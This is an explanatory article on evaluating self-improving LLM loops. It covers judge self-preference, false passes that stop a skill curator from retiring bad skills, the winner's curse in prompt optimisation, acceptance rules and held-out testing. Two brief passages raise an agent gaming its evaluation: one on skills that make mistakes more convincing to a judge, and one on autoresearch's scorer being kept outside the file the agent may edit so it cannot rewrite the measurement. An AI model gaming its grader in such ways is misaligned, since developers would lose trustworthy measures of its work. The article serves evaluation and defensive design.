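*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, from self-recognition, its ability to tell them from other texts. A model can show self-preference without self-recognition. Mahbub and Feng report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that frontier models can pick out their own outputs even without labels.

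A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated these explanations using tasks with checkable answers. Strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when they were wrong, they stuck to their own answer more often than weaker models did, especially on maths and general-knowledge questions.

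Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to separate quality from bias on open-ended questions. Twenty models each answered 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the same answer won both times. Self-preference is then:

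bias = share of pairs in which the model picks its own answer − share of pairs between two other models in which it picks an answer designated in advance

| Model | Picks its own | Picks the designated answer | Bias, in points | Accuracy on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
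| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no statistically significant lean. The last column shows how often a model picked the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B looks perfectly fair, but it was close to guessing on this test. Skill at judging did not guarantee fairness either. Of the 13 models that reached 80%, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and only three fell in between.

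These figures depend on the paired answers being equally good. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 points allowed within a pair. But Yang, Hu and colleagues reached similar conclusions with tolerances from 0 to 0.75, and people who sorted the hardest cases agreed with the equal-or-unequal label 79.8% of the time.

Subtracting the baseline may also leave other biases in the measure of self-preference. If a judge favors long answers and writes longer ones than other models do, it will pick its own more often than the baseline predicts, even if it doesn't favor them for being its own.

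Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter comparison. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the judge preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again. A judge that is merely unsure about a hard question should favour both weaker answers to the same degree.

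On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured when repeating four earlier studies. Once they corrected for it, about half the results lost statistical significance. Llama 4 Scout's self-preference on reading-comprehension questions fell from 35.3% to 6.5%. Gemma 2 9B's fell less on open-ended questions, from 43.5% to 22.9%. The models are mostly older than those Yang, Hu and colleagues tested, so the two studies don't establish how large the bias is in current judges. But they do suggest that a raw rate of self-selection is nearly useless as evidence.

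When one model both writes and judges every candidate, a general bias toward its own text can't favor one version over another, because it wrote both. Mistakes shared by the generator and the judge are the greater danger, and choosing a judge from another family doesn't remove it. In one *EngTrace* test, excluding the judge from the generator's own family changed scores by at most 0.006. Yet, with one model's responses set aside, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it evaluated.

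### A loop that learns from failures

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, followed false passes through a complete loop. The agent in their study keeps a library of *skills*, short pieces of written guidance that a program adds to its prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, using at most one skill on each.
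2. The grader passes or fails each result.
3. The program looks for failures that recur and writes new skills to prevent them.
4. A component called the curator retires any skill whose results pass 45% of the time or less, once it has at least 24 trials.

Zhang and colleagues study a failure they call a "blind curator". If the grader passes bad results, the curator no longer has the evidence it needs to retire a bad skill. The library holds at most 12 skills, and when full it also evicts skills to make room.

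The main task is writing sections of research reports. The agent receives a closed set of evidence cards and has to cite them. Five rule-based checks test for a citation to a card outside the set, an unregistered figure label, a number with no source, a broken cross-reference and a missing summary. A section passes only if it has none of these faults.

### Planting defects in 155 report sections

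To find out what each grader could detect, the researchers took 155 clean sections and made seven copies of each, with one planted defect per copy. Five of the defects broke rules that the checks enforce. The other two left every citation and label intact but changed the meaning. One reversed a claim, for instance from "growth" to "decline", and the other changed a digit so that the sentence no longer matched its source.

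| Planted defect | Flagged by rule-based checks | Flagged by LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each of the five rule violations | 100% | Often, with little change in the quality score for some |
| Reversed claim | 0% | 92.7% |
| Altered number | 5% | 98.5% |

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not told which sections were faulty. Zhang and colleagues say the judge and agent come from different model families, but the agent in their main report-writing experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two may share some weaknesses.

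The checks and the judge caught largely different defects, which is a reason to use both. A broken cross-reference or a missing summary barely changed the judge's quality score, even though the judge often raised a concern about structural faults. A loop that uses only the score would miss those concerns, so a developer should test the number or verdict that the loop will use.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a second judge, which later supplied pass-or-fail verdicts inside the loop. It ran on the same model as the agent and had strict instructions. It passed only about 1% of 280 sections with planted defects, but it also failed about 95% of 42 good sections, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling good sections from defective ones.

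### The false-pass threshold

A short calculation shows when a lenient grader stops the curator from working. Let *p* be the share of a skill's results that are truly good, and let *q* be the grader's false-pass rate. Suppose for now that the grader never fails a good result. All the good results pass, and so does a share *q* of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = *p* + *q*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*

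Take a skill that truly passes 30% of the time. The curator retires skills at or below 0.45, so it should retire this one.

| Grading errors | Observed pass rate | Curator's decision |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 0.30 | Retire |
| Symmetric noise of 0.20 | 0.38 | Retire |
| False-pass rate of 0.20 | 0.44 | Retire |
| False-pass rate of 0.25 | 0.475 | Keep |
| False-pass rate of 0.45 | 0.615 | Keep |

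With symmetric noise of 0.20, the grader marks a fifth of passes as failures and a fifth of failures as passes. A skill with a true pass rate of 0.30 therefore has an observed rate of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. The errors partly cancel, and the skill stays below the threshold. If the grader only mistakes failures for passes, no opposite errors offset the inflation, and the weakest skills' scores rise most because they have the most failures.

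More data doesn't help. With a false-pass rate of 0.25, chance alone would put this skill below the line a little over a third of the time after 24 trials, but only about 6% of the time after 1,000, because the estimate converges on the wrong value of 0.475.

Setting the observed rate equal to 0.45 and solving for *p* gives the worst true record that still escapes retirement:

retire only if *p* ≤ (0.45 − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

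At *q* = 0.20, the curator retires skills with a true pass rate of up to 31%, and at *q* = 0.40, only those with a rate of up to 8%. The limit reaches zero at *q* = 0.45. Above that, even a skill that always fails appears to pass more than 45% of the time, so the curator retires skills only occasionally, by chance on a small sample.

False fails change the slope of the formula but not its lowest value. If *f* is the false-fail rate:

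observed pass rate = (1 − *q* − *f*)*p* + *q*

For the retailer's judge, with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.6*p* + 0.3, so a curator using it would retire only skills whose true pass rate is 25% or less. With the judges in *Beyond Consensus*, whose false-pass rates are above 0.75, the curator would retire none. For the strict judge, the formula gives 0.04*p* + 0.01, which never exceeds 0.05, so the curator would retire every skill that reached 24 trials, however good.

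The threshold depends on the retirement line staying fixed. A developer who knew that *q* was 0.25 could move the line to 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25, or about 0.59, and retire the right skills again. That works only if *q* is the same for every skill. A biased judge passes some kinds of mistakes far more often than others, so each skill may need its own line.

### What the curator did under planted bias

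Zhang and colleagues tested the threshold by adding errors of a known size to the rule-based checks' verdicts during the loop, then evaluating the agent with the accurate checks. They ran each condition three times, for 12 rounds each time, on 71 sections that the agent had failed at least once in three attempts.

The curator retired an average of 1.3 skills per run with accurate grading and 0.7 to 1.0 with symmetric noise. At false-pass rates of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7, it retired an average of 0, 0.3 and 0. These numbers are small, but the difference was clearer on a harder set of 58 sections, where the curator retired about seven skills per run under accurate or noisy grading and none at a false-pass rate of 0.45. On programming problems with unit tests, retirements fell to 0.3 per run at a false-pass rate of 0.7.

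On the 71 sections, skill retirement had already stopped at a false-pass rate of 0.2, well before the theoretical limit. The agent was competent, so few of its skills fell below the 31% mark that applies at that rate.

The total number of removals looked normal in many of these runs because a full library kept removing skills to make room for new ones. To a developer who tracked only that total, the library would have seemed to be renewing itself.

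With the strict judge, the curator retired an average of 10.3 skills per run. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that retirement still works under a strict judge. Given the judge's error rates, the high count is at least as consistent with a curator that retires good and bad skills alike.

The effect on the reports was small. In the worst condition, a false-pass rate of 0.45, the agent's pass rate was 6.5 percentage points lower than with accurate grading, a difference of fewer than two of the 28 evaluation sections. At a false-pass rate of 0.7, it was 3.9 points higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge that misses about half the failures does the most harm, because the loop still catches enough failures to write new skills but can't remove the bad ones. Their follow-up undercuts this explanation. When they compared libraries from accurate and biased runs section by section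 on the harder set, they found no detectable difference in quality (*p* = 0.61), and even the library from the accurate run did not detectably beat having no skills. The study is good evidence that lenient grading stops the loop from retiring skills, but weak evidence about how much that harms the reports.

The planted errors also stayed the same throughout each run. If a skill led the agent to phrase its mistakes more convincingly, the false-pass rate would rise as the loop ran, and a test before launch would not reveal the increase.

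### Testing a grader before connecting it

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a design for this kind of test and calls it paired fault injection. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers break working code on purpose to see whether their tests catch it. Combined with human labels, it gives a procedure that a developer can complete before the loop changes anything:

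1. Collect outputs that an expert has confirmed are good. Copy each one and plant a single defect in the copy, recording its type, its location and the harm it could do. Someone other than the grader should confirm that the defect is real.
2. Run the grader on the good and faulty versions separately, with the same prompt and settings that the loop will use. Count how much more often it fails the faulty version. A grader that fails everything will catch every defect, and only the good versions reveal the problem.
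3. Add a few controls with an obvious verdict. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) asked judges which parts of a skill had survived rewriting, and as a control gave them a skill from an unrelated task. Two judges wrongly marked only 1.3% and 1.5% of the parts as having survived.
4. Have experts label a random sample of the system's real outputs, including ones that the grader passed. Planted defects show what the grader can miss, but only real outputs show how common each kind of mistake is. Where some tasks have executable tests, these can supply further labels. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge that read only the text of a skill agreed with such tests on which of two skills was better in 108 of 126 pairs.
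5. Compute the false-pass and false-fail rates separately for each type of output and each type of defect. *EvoSpatial* (2026) reports that its judge accepted 9% of unsupported cases for written skills and 6% for small programs. Repeating the test is no substitute for the labels, since that judge repeated its own verdicts 91.3% of the time but agreed with people on only 85.3% of cases.
6. Decide whether to connect the grader, and for which outputs.

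Suppose the retailer follows this procedure with 40 good answers and four types of planted defect. The judge fails four of the 40 good answers, a false-fail rate of 10%. The other results, again invented, are:

| Planted defect | Faulty answers passed, of 40 | False-pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong number of days | 1 | 2.5% |
| "Can" changed to "cannot", or the reverse | 2 | 5% |
| Missing condition, such as a restocking fee | 5 | 12.5% |
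| Irrelevant policy clause offered as the reason | 36 | 90% |
| All types | 44 | 27.5% |

The overall rate of 27.5% is close to the 30% the retailer's expert found in real answers and below the curator's limit of 45%. For a single report, the retailer could correct the pass rate with the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

The judge's error rate on the last type of defect makes it unsuitable for a loop. The overall false-pass rate holds only for the current mix of mistakes. The loop would shift that mix towards irrelevant clauses, as in the earlier example of the two edits, and the false-pass rate would climb towards 90%. The retailer could still use the judge for answers that quote no clause, where it performs well, and have an expert or a separate check decide whether each quoted clause applies to the customer's question.

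## Turning scores into accepted changes

Once the retailer has a usable grader, it still needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. The usual rule, which researchers call *greedy* acceptance, is to score several candidate edits on the selection set and keep the best one if it beats the current version. This rule overstates progress even when the grader makes no mistakes, because the selection set is only a sample of the questions the assistant will face.

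Suppose the assistant answers 70% of all customer questions correctly, and the optimiser proposes four rewrites of the assistant's instructions, none of which changes that figure. When tested on 16 questions, each rewrite scores above or below 70% by luck. If the four scores vary independently, the highest will be about 81% on average. The loop keeps that rewrite and records a false gain of about 11 points.

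Each score is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest gives a consistent overestimate, because the candidate with the best score has probably also had good luck. This is the *winner's curse*, named after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

### How large the overstatement is

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the average overstatement for the best-scoring of several candidates. Rearranged, their formula is:

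overstatement = κ<sub>*K*</sub> × (*v*/*n*) / √(*s*² + *v*/*n*)

- *K* is the number of candidates and *n* is the number of items in the selection set.
- *s* is the true spread, meaning the standard deviation of the candidates' real effects on accuracy.
- *v* is half the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates. On each item, subtract one candidate's score (1 or 0) from the other's, take the variance of those differences and halve it. Two equally good candidates that disagree on a tenth of the items have a *v* of 0.05.
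- κ<sub>*K*</sub> is the average value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Take four candidates with a *v* of 0.05 and a true spread of 2 points, or 0.02. With 16 items, *v*/*n* is 0.003125 and *s*² is 0.0004, so the overstatement is 1.03 × 0.003125 / √0.003525 = 0.054, or 5.4 points. The same calculation for larger sets gives:

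| Items | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Its true lead | Overstatement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With a larger evaluation set, the reported gain is closer to the truth and the selected candidate is better, with its true lead rising from 0.7 to 1.7 points. Proposing more candidates on a small set exaggerates the reported gain further. With 16 candidates and 16 items, it would be 9.3 points too high.

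The formula assumes bell-shaped errors and a selection set that no earlier decision has used. It also describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to keep it, and that decision selects on the score a second time. Suppose a single rewrite makes the assistant 5 points worse, and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points. Greedy acceptance would keep the rewrite about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect would be 7.6 points too high on average, so the rewrite would be logged as an average gain of 2.6 points.

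### What more items can't fix

A larger selection set reduces the winner's curse, which comes from luck, but it does not reduce a grader's bias. The biased judge in the earlier example preferred the useless edit, which only added policy clauses, on 12 questions in every 100, and never preferred the edit that repaired ten bad answers. With 16 questions, the two edits would tie about 13% of the time and the useless one would win the rest. With 256, it would win almost every time.

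When scores rise but customers notice no improvement, the remedy depends on whether the cause is the winner's curse or a biased grader. If it is the winner's curse, the gain will shrink when the same grader scores fresh questions. If the grader is biased, the gain will stay the same on fresh questions, and the developer can detect the bias only with a better source of labels.

### What happened in real loops

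Hu and Tang measured the curse in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks, which were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). A program compared each output with a known answer, so grader bias did not affect the results.

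Each loop starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every cycle, the model receives the current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on the same selection set each time, and the researchers check accuracy on 600 held-out items.

In some runs they scored every candidate on the held-out items, which showed how often rewrites helped. First-cycle rewrites often did, and on TREC at least 75% of them improved on the starting instruction. After the first cycle, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the task and model, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy in every setting. Using stronger models to propose the rewrites made little difference. A loop therefore spends most of its cycles choosing among mostly harmful edits, some of which look good by luck.

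Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses for the main comparison before the runs began. They ran a 20-cycle greedy loop eight times per setting. In the table, the gap is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Task and model | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC, 1.5B | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
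| TREC, 7B | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, selection scores ended 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. This gap was significantly smaller with 256 items in every case except Banking77 (*p* = 0.058). The 16-item Banking77 loops are the most worrying for a developer because their selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

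The formula was reasonably accurate on average. With 16 items, a version that accounts for the acceptance filter predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points for changes kept in the loops' first cycle, when the selection set was still fresh. The observed average was 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions, so a developer can use the formula for a rough estimate but not to correct a particular result.

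Newer models and established optimisers showed the same pattern. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already competent, its measured gain on TREC with 16 items was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. GEPA, an optimiser that revises a program's instructions based on its failures, was started from its own best program with 16 validation items. Its validation scores rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA uses these validation scores to choose between programs, and its published results rely on separate test sets.

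### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Greedy acceptance keeps many lucky edits, so the obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence. Most of the proposed rules compare the new and current versions item by item, counting a win when only the new version gets an item right and a loss when only the current version does. Items that both versions get right or both get wrong don't show which is better.

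*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the decision whether to accept a change as a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on each item where the old and new versions disagree. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The program accepts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That limit holds even though the program checks after every item, so it can stop early when the evidence is clear.

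Suppose a rewrite of the retailer's instructions has five wins and one loss on 16 questions:

| Rule | Keeps the change if | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Wins exceed losses | Keep |
| Two to one | Wins exceed twice the losses | Keep |
| McNemar's test at 5% | Luck would produce such a lead less than 5% of the time | Reject (10.9%) |
| PACE | The stake reaches 20 | Reject (3.8) |

The two-to-one rule comes from *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, which argues that breaking something that worked is worse for users than leaving it unchanged. None of these rules protects against a biased grader. On the retailer's 100 questions, the edit that always quotes a clause would pass all four, with 21 wins and no losses.

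ZayxShawn's results support strict acceptance rules. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the loop scored edits on the same 40 problems each time. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. On maths problems, greedy loops kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false, meaning that they brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 problems. PACE kept only the one real improvement. When no large gain was available, PACE kept almost no changes. Greedy loops kept 13 to 21 per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

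Hu and Tang reached a less encouraging result by measuring the accuracy of the whole run. They tested McNemar's test and two other rules. *Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half. A *Bayes gate* shrinks each measured gain according to what rewrites typically did in an earlier pilot run, and keeps the change only if the adjusted gain is still positive. The real gains with 16 items, in points, were:

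| Task and model | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC, 1.5B | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |

Across all four settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study could reliably have detected a 3.2-point advantage for the Bayes gate, so a smaller benefit remains possible. McNemar's test accepted only three changes in the 16 TREC runs. It kept out bad edits but also rejected most of the good ones.

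The two studies conflict less than they seem to. ZayxShawn counted how many accepted changes were false, and the planted improvement was large enough for any sensible test to find. Even in that study, greedy loops and PACE finished with the same average gain of 57 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the planted gain was only 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and greedy acceptance captured all 18. A strict rule therefore suits a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary changes, for instance because someone has to review each one. The case for using strict rules to reach higher accuracy is weaker.

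Other evidence is more favourable. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a paired test that penalises losses more heavily than it rewards wins, and reports improvements over greedy acceptance on five benchmarks with four models. Hu and Tang did not test that rule, nor did they study agents or coding tasks. The two-to-one rule belongs to a method that beat competing methods on six benchmarks, but the method differed from them in several other ways, so its success is weak evidence for the rule. Nobody has yet settled which rule works best over a long run.

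### Reusing or redrawing the selection set

Hu and Tang found that the Bayes gate did help when they tested decisions one at a time on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, while the gate's decisions raised it by an average of 0.28. They suspect that this advantage disappeared over whole runs because reusing the selection set unintentionally makes greedy acceptance stricter.

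Suppose a version with a true accuracy of 70% is selected after a lucky score of 81% on 16 questions. If the loop reuses those questions, the next candidate has to beat 81%, not 70%. Hu and Tang call this effect *lock-in*. It blocks harmful rewrites, but it may also block useful ones. Consistent with lock-in, changes that replaced an already selected version overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points with 16 items, compared with 9.7 points in the model for a fresh set. The experiment did not isolate the cause.

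Drawing new questions every cycle removes the threshold. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the loop kept 33 changes instead of 16 and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence against redrawing, because there were only three runs and the two groups differed in other ways, but it suggests that fresh questions alone won't fix a greedy loop whose proposals are mostly harmful. Redrawing also needs a steady supply of questions with reliable labels.

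The case for keeping the selection set away from the optimiser that proposes edits is stronger, because an optimiser that reads failures from that set can write instructions that fit those particular questions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test in which a greedy loop used the same 20 examples to propose edits and to check them. The average gain on those examples reached 24.44 points, but the gain on 100 test questions was smaller. Hu and Tang avoided the problem in their main study by drawing the failures from a separate pool of 256 items.

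### Choosing the size of the set

On TREC, a larger selection set produced instructions that scored 10.5 points higher for the smaller model and 6.4 points higher for the larger one. It had no detectable benefit on GSM8K. MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions, gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

GEPA gained about as much with 16 validation items as with 256. Both versions had the same total number of evaluations, but scoring a candidate on 16 items takes one-sixteenth as many, so the smaller set let GEPA search far more candidates. After 2,250 evaluations, it had 91 programs to choose from with 16 items and only nine with 256. A small set also makes each cycle faster. It can therefore be a reasonable way to search, provided the developer does not trust the resulting scores.

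The retailer can use how often two versions disagree to make a rough estimate of how many questions it needs. If two rewrites disagree on a tenth of the questions, it needs about 1,000 questions to distinguish a 2-point difference from luck. If the optimiser is still finding 10-point improvements, a few dozen may be enough.

### A held-out set that decides nothing

To measure the real gain, a developer needs items that play no part in any decision, whatever rule the loop uses. Scoring the starting and current versions on these items gives an unbiased estimate of the difference, as long as the grader is sound. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring both versions on 64 held-out items took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget, and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

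An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. If the retailer's old and new versions disagree on 20% of questions, the standard error of the measured gain is roughly √(0.2/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. With 64 questions, the standard error is 5.6 points and a 95% interval extends about 11 points either side of the estimate. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval extends about 4 points either side.

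A held-out set loses its value once its results influence the loop. If the retailer runs five loops and deploys the one with the best held-out score, that score is subject to the winner's curse too. The same happens more slowly when a developer keeps adjusting the loop until the held-out score improves. A held-out set also inherits the bias of whatever labels it, so scoring it with the judge that favors clauses would reproduce the entire false gain.

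The held-out items should also resemble the questions the assistant will face later. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, 21 skills improved an agent's results on its training tasks, but only five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, while 13 kept part of it and three kept none. The skills that carried over badly often applied a fix for one task to every task, such as always creating a summary file when only some tasks need one.

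### Reporting a gain

When labelled items are too scarce for a separate held-out set, a developer can split the same pool repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first freeze a shortlist of candidates from a search, then divide a pool of unused items in half ten times. Each time, they use one half to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the candidates. They report the average over the ten splits, with a confidence interval that allows for chance in both steps.

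On maths and law questions with eleven open models, the winner's own score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, which was sometimes enough to make a tuned version look better than the default when it was worse. But part of that gap is the winner's true lead over the other candidates. The reference value leaves out much of this lead because a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, which keeps the reference close to the shortlist's average.

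Hu and Tang also used the loop's own logs to correct the reported gain, which needs no extra evaluations. The correction removed nearly all of the average overstatement with 16 items, but under greedy acceptance it still left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. They recommend reporting a held-out score and its standard error beside the selection score.

A report also needs to show how much scores move when nothing has changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, using settings that should have given identical answers. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of this kind of variation came from how the server batched requests. When the researchers sampled each problem 128 times and compared success rates, only one apparent change remained. To run the same check, the retailer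 only has to evaluate the unchanged assistant twice.

The last comparison is between a feedback loop and other uses of the same budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that revise the program around an agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, these loops did no better than simple methods that used a comparable budget for extra computation while solving each task. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, loops that adapted the program to each task beat a search with a matched budget by 80%.

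## How much a faster cycle gains

Automated grading shortens only one step of the cycle. Suppose the retailer's experts take five days to grade a batch of answers and the other steps together take one day. An LLM judge that grades the batch in an hour is 120 times as fast as the experts, but the whole cycle shrinks from six days to 25 hours, which makes it only about 5.8 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this limit *Amdahl's law*. If one step takes up a share *f* of the cycle and becomes *s* times as fast:

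overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is 5/6 and *s* is 120. Even an instant judge would make the loop only six times as fast, so to save more time the retailer has to shorten the remaining day. If it cut that day to two hours, a cycle would take three hours and the loop would run 48 times as fast as it did with the experts.

At 25 hours per cycle, the loop completes 57 cycles in 60 days, compared with ten for the experts. The value of the extra cycles depends on how much each one actually changes the system. The table sets the starting quality at 1.

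| True change per cycle | After 10 cycles | After 57 cycles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain of 1% | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Gain of 0.17% | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Loss of 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The fast loop can match the slow one even with a fairly poor judge. If the judge's mistakes wiped out more than four-fifths of each cycle's gain, leaving 0.17%, 57 cycles would still achieve as much as ten cycles with the experts. But if each accepted change does slight harm, the fast loop ends 11% below where it started, compared with 2% for the slow loop.

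A loss of 0.2% is far too small to notice in any one cycle. An assistant that started at 70% accuracy would fall to about 69% in the slow loop and 62% in the fast one. A held-out set of 400 questions, accurate to about 4 points either way, would reveal the drop in the fast loop but not in the slow one.

### Falling, steady and rising gains

An assistant that answers 70% of questions correctly can't become 1.76 times as accurate, because 100% is only 1.43 times 70%. A steady 1% gain per cycle is more plausible for a measure like cost or running time. In many loops, the gains shrink as the easy faults run out. For example, Hu and Tang's first-cycle rewrites often helped, but most later ones did harm.

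Gains could also grow if each improvement made the next one easier to find. The three invented loops below all gain 1% in their first cycle.

| Gain in later cycles | After 10 cycles | After 57 cycles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shrinks by a twentieth each cycle | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Stays at 1% | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Grows by a fiftieth each cycle | 1.12 | 2.82 |

The shrinking loop cannot exceed 1.22, so after 57 cycles, running it faster adds almost nothing. After ten cycles, though, the three loops are within about 3 points of one another, and few developers could tell them apart.

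Only the last of these loops compounds in the sense that matters for long-run speed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this effect *recursive gain*, which occurs when a system helps build a successor that needs less work for a similar gain, or gains more from the same resources. The retailer's assistant doesn't meet this definition. It gets better at explaining the returns policy, but the separate optimiser that writes the edits and the separate judge that scores them don't improve.

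The loop compounds only if an improvement helps produce later improvements. A better model may write better training examples for the next cycle. If it also does the grading, it may learn to spot subtler mistakes. A model that writes code or designs experiments may speed up the research itself. The first two effects can quickly stop producing gains, as they did within a few rounds in Song and colleagues' experiments.

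Progress per month is a poor test of whether improvements compound. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that monthly progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, because more people or machines work in parallel and share their results. For a direct test, the developer would give the original system and its tenth successor the same starting program, number of attempts and computing budget, then compare their true gains. If the successor's gain is no larger, the loop has been adding improvements without getting better at finding them.

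### 700 experiments in two days

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released a program called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives an AI coding agent a 630-line script that trains a small language model. From the accounts in Kahn (2026), *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, and VentureBeat, one cycle goes like this:

1. The agent reads the script and chooses a change, such as a different learning rate or number of layers.
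2. It edits the one file it may change and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes.
3. A scoring program outside that file measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better.
4. If the figure has fallen, the change stays. Otherwise the agent undoes it.

The fixed time makes the experiments comparable. The agent keeps a bigger network that learns more from each example but runs more slowly only if it scores better after five minutes. The scoring program is outside the agent's file, so the agent can't improve the score by rewriting the measurement.

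The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 useful changes. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fewer than 3% of the experiments had produced a useful change, and each change shortened training by about 0.6% on average. A researcher who tried ten changes a day would have needed ten weeks to run all 700 experiments.

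This is a single run, reported by the program's author. One user asked whether so many experiments would eventually make the validation set unreliable, which is the winner's curse again. That concern applies most to the agent's own scores, which were measured on the same text used to choose which changes to keep. In an earlier overnight run, 126 experiments reduced that score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. The 11% figure is better evidence because it comes from a larger model and a different measure.

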